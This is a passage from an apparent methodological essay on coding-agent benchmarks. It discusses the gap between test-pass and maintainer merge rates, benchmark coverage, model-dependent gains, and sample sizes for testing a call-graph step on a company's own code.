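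As a control, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, merge rates were still 24.2 percentage points below test-pass rates on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style, but others for breaking other code or not fixing the issue.

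The gap also varied between projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for sphinx and 43 for pytest. Three projects are too few to predict the gap on a fourth.

A method's benchmark gain may be smaller once maintainers review its changes. If maintainers would merge half of the changes that pass, with or without the call-graph step, the 45 newly solved tasks add 22.5 merges and the 15 lost ones remove 7.5. The step's net gain is then 15 merges, or 3 points instead of 6.

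The 185 tasks that the model solves both with and without the shortlist could matter more. The shortlist might lead the model to patch the nearest function when the proper fix belongs elsewhere. If maintainers then merged 42% of those 185 changes instead of 50%, the project would lose about 15 merges. That would cancel the whole gain in merges, but the benchmark would still show a 6-point gain.

In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 51 test-passing changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 60 from Claude 4 Opus, but the share of tasks that ended in an acceptable change was barely higher for Claude 4 Opus. Many of the newer model's additional test-passing changes had poor code quality.

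METR notes several limits of its own study. The agents had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better prompts might fix many of the style problems. The maintainers also reviewed changes for old issues without their usual automatic checks. The study is therefore evidence that a resolved rate shouldn't be read as a merge rate, but not that agents can't write acceptable code. The call-graph team can check its own gain by asking maintainers to review a shuffled sample of changes made with and without the step.

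### Projects that never enter a benchmark

The filters that remove projects without tests or a working build also apply to private code, since each commercial task in SWE-bench Pro needed both. Any benchmark that uses tests to judge solutions is unlikely to include a system that runs only on a company's own servers, or the work of a team that makes its requests in meetings.

Reweighting can't recover these projects, because they have no measured gain to weight. The team can only calculate a range.

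Suppose 60% of a company's work is in projects like those tested, where the step gains 4 points, and 40% is in old services without tests. If the team assumes only that the gain on the old services lies between −10 and +10 points, the overall gain lies between:

0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6 points

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 points

Testing a thousand more projects of the first kind would make the 4 more precise but leave the range 8 points wide.

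Benchmarks that don't rely on tests can cover some of these projects. Yang and colleagues used known bugs as their reference and Liu and colleagues used written criteria, both with language models as judges. In *PACE-Bench*, the models' judgments matched those of three technical reviewers on 95.2% of criteria, and patches with the expected names but empty functions scored only 4 out of 100.

These approaches still leave out some projects and bugs. Yang and colleagues chose only open-source projects with more than 2,000 pull requests and 200 contributors, and dropped tasks whose environment didn't build. A bug that nobody has noticed can't become a task either. For a project that no benchmark covers, the team can measure the share of calls with a known target and use it to predict the gain, but somebody still has to test that prediction.

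### When the model or the project changes

A method often compensates for a weakness in a model, so its gain can disappear when the next model doesn't have that weakness. Yang and colleagues saw this when they replaced the standard review prompt, which asks for important findings only, with one that asks for a comprehensive list ranked by severity. The table shows how the new prompt changed the share of bugs that each model found in its first five comments on the open-source tasks.

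| Model | Comments per review, standard prompt | Gain on bugs found before merging | Gain on bugs found after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.4 | +4.2 | +5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | +5.6 | +5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | +5.5 | +6.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | +0.3 | −1.8 |

The prompt did almost nothing for Opus 5, even though three models from two companies had gained about 5 points, which would normally be good evidence that it works on any strong model. Opus 5 still had room to improve, since it missed 36% of the bugs that developers had found after merging. But it already wrote more than twice as many comments as the other three models, so asking for more had little effect. Counting the first ten comments instead of five raises its gains only to 1.2 and 1.6 points.

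The cost of a scaffold can also change with the model. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 started an average of 0.1 sub-agents per review and Opus 5 started 9.0, which sharply increased the cost.

The call-graph step could also become less useful with a model that traces calls well by itself, because the shortlist would help little and still add tokens. The project can change too. The graph improves if developers add type annotations and gets worse if they move to a plugin system. METR points out that maintainers' standards may also shift as agents write more of the code.

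The team can rerun the test on the same tasks whenever it changes models, provided it hasn't tuned on them and the new model hasn't trained on them. This is practical because the tasks already exist, so a rerun takes much less work than the first test. Until the team reruns the test, the claim should name the model and the date. Testing several models at the start helps, but nobody could have predicted the fourth row of the table from the first three.

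### Testing a method on one's own repository

A company can avoid many of these problems by testing the method on its own finished work. Yang and colleagues recommend this for review agents, and the procedure for the call-graph step is similar:

1. Draw tasks at random from recently finished changes, using the same records as for the profile of the company's work. Include changes without tests.
2. Restore the code to the commit before each change, with the request as somebody first wrote it. Besides the usual routes of leakage, block access to tickets and chat messages that describe the fix.
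3. Run the model with and without the step, using the same scaffold and limits.
4. Run the tests where they exist. For the other changes, ask developers who know the code to accept or reject each result without telling them which version produced it.
5. Count the tasks that only one version solved, and compare the gain with a minimum chosen in advance.

Preparing the tasks takes more work than running them. To find bugs that reviewers had caught before merging, Yang and colleagues sampled 8,639 comment threads and kept 865. They checked 40 of their finished tasks by hand and judged 37 valid. You can keep changes without usable tests if developers judge the results, as in step 4, but this takes up the developers' time.

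The number of tasks needed depends on the size of the gain and on how many outcomes the step changes. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs roughly:

tasks = 7.84 × (share of tasks changed − gain²) / gain²

On Verified, the step changed the outcome of 60 tasks out of 500, or 12%. With that share, the formula gives:

| True gain | Tasks needed |
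|---|---|
| 10 points | 90 |
| 6 points | 250 |
| 4 points | 580 |
| 2 points | 2,300 |

The formula doesn't include variation between projects because the company wants to know about only one codebase. Even so, few teams have 580 suitable changes. Repeated runs reduce the noise somewhat, and a smaller test can still reveal a large gain or serious harm.

Liu and colleagues' experiment shows how little a small test can establish. They compared Qwen3.7-Max with and without extra information about the repository on 28 Alibaba tasks. Pointers to locations in the code, the input most similar to the call-graph step's shortlist, lowered the average score by 0.7 points, while knowledge matched to the task raised it by 0.7 points.

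Across three repeats of an unchanged configuration, a task's score had a standard deviation of 8.77 points on average. When two configurations are each run once on 28 tasks, that noise alone gives the difference between their mean scores a standard error of about 8.77 × √2 / √28 = 2.3 points. A real gain of 4 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

A company with few tasks can combine its own result with the test on other projects. The average gain in that test was 4 points, with a standard error of 1.5, and the standard deviation between projects was 4. Before any local test, the company's expected gain is therefore 4 points, with a standard deviation of 4.3. Suppose the company then tries 60 tasks, and with the step the model solves seven it otherwise fails and fails one it otherwise solves. The local gain is 10 points, with a standard error of 4.5.

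| Evidence | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Other projects only | 4 points | −5.5 to 13.5 |
| 60 local tasks only | 10 points | 1.1 to 18.9 |
| Both | 6.8 points | 0.7 to 12.9 |

The combined estimate weights each source by its precision, which gives the local test 47% of the weight. If the step had lost seven tasks and solved one, the combined estimate would be about −2.6 points, a good reason not to adopt the step despite the favourable result elsewhere. The calculation assumes that the company's codebase is similar to the test projects. If the codebase is one of the systems that no benchmark could include, the company should rely mainly on the local result.

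Local tasks can also become development tasks. Alibaba's engineers studied their scaffold's failures on the 43 *PACE-Bench* tasks, revised it and reran them. Over three releases, the average score rose from 59.4 to 63.0. The revisions may well have improved the scaffold generally, but part of the rise could come from fitting it to those tasks. Tuning on older code changes and testing on newer ones avoids this.

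A company's test on its own code provides little evidence about other projects, because it covers only one project however many tasks it includes. Companies also have less reason to publish disappointing trials. If twenty companies agreed in advance to run the same frozen version of the method and publish their counts of tasks gained and lost, along with the share of calls with a known target, an outsider could estimate how much the gain varies across private projects without seeing any of their code.
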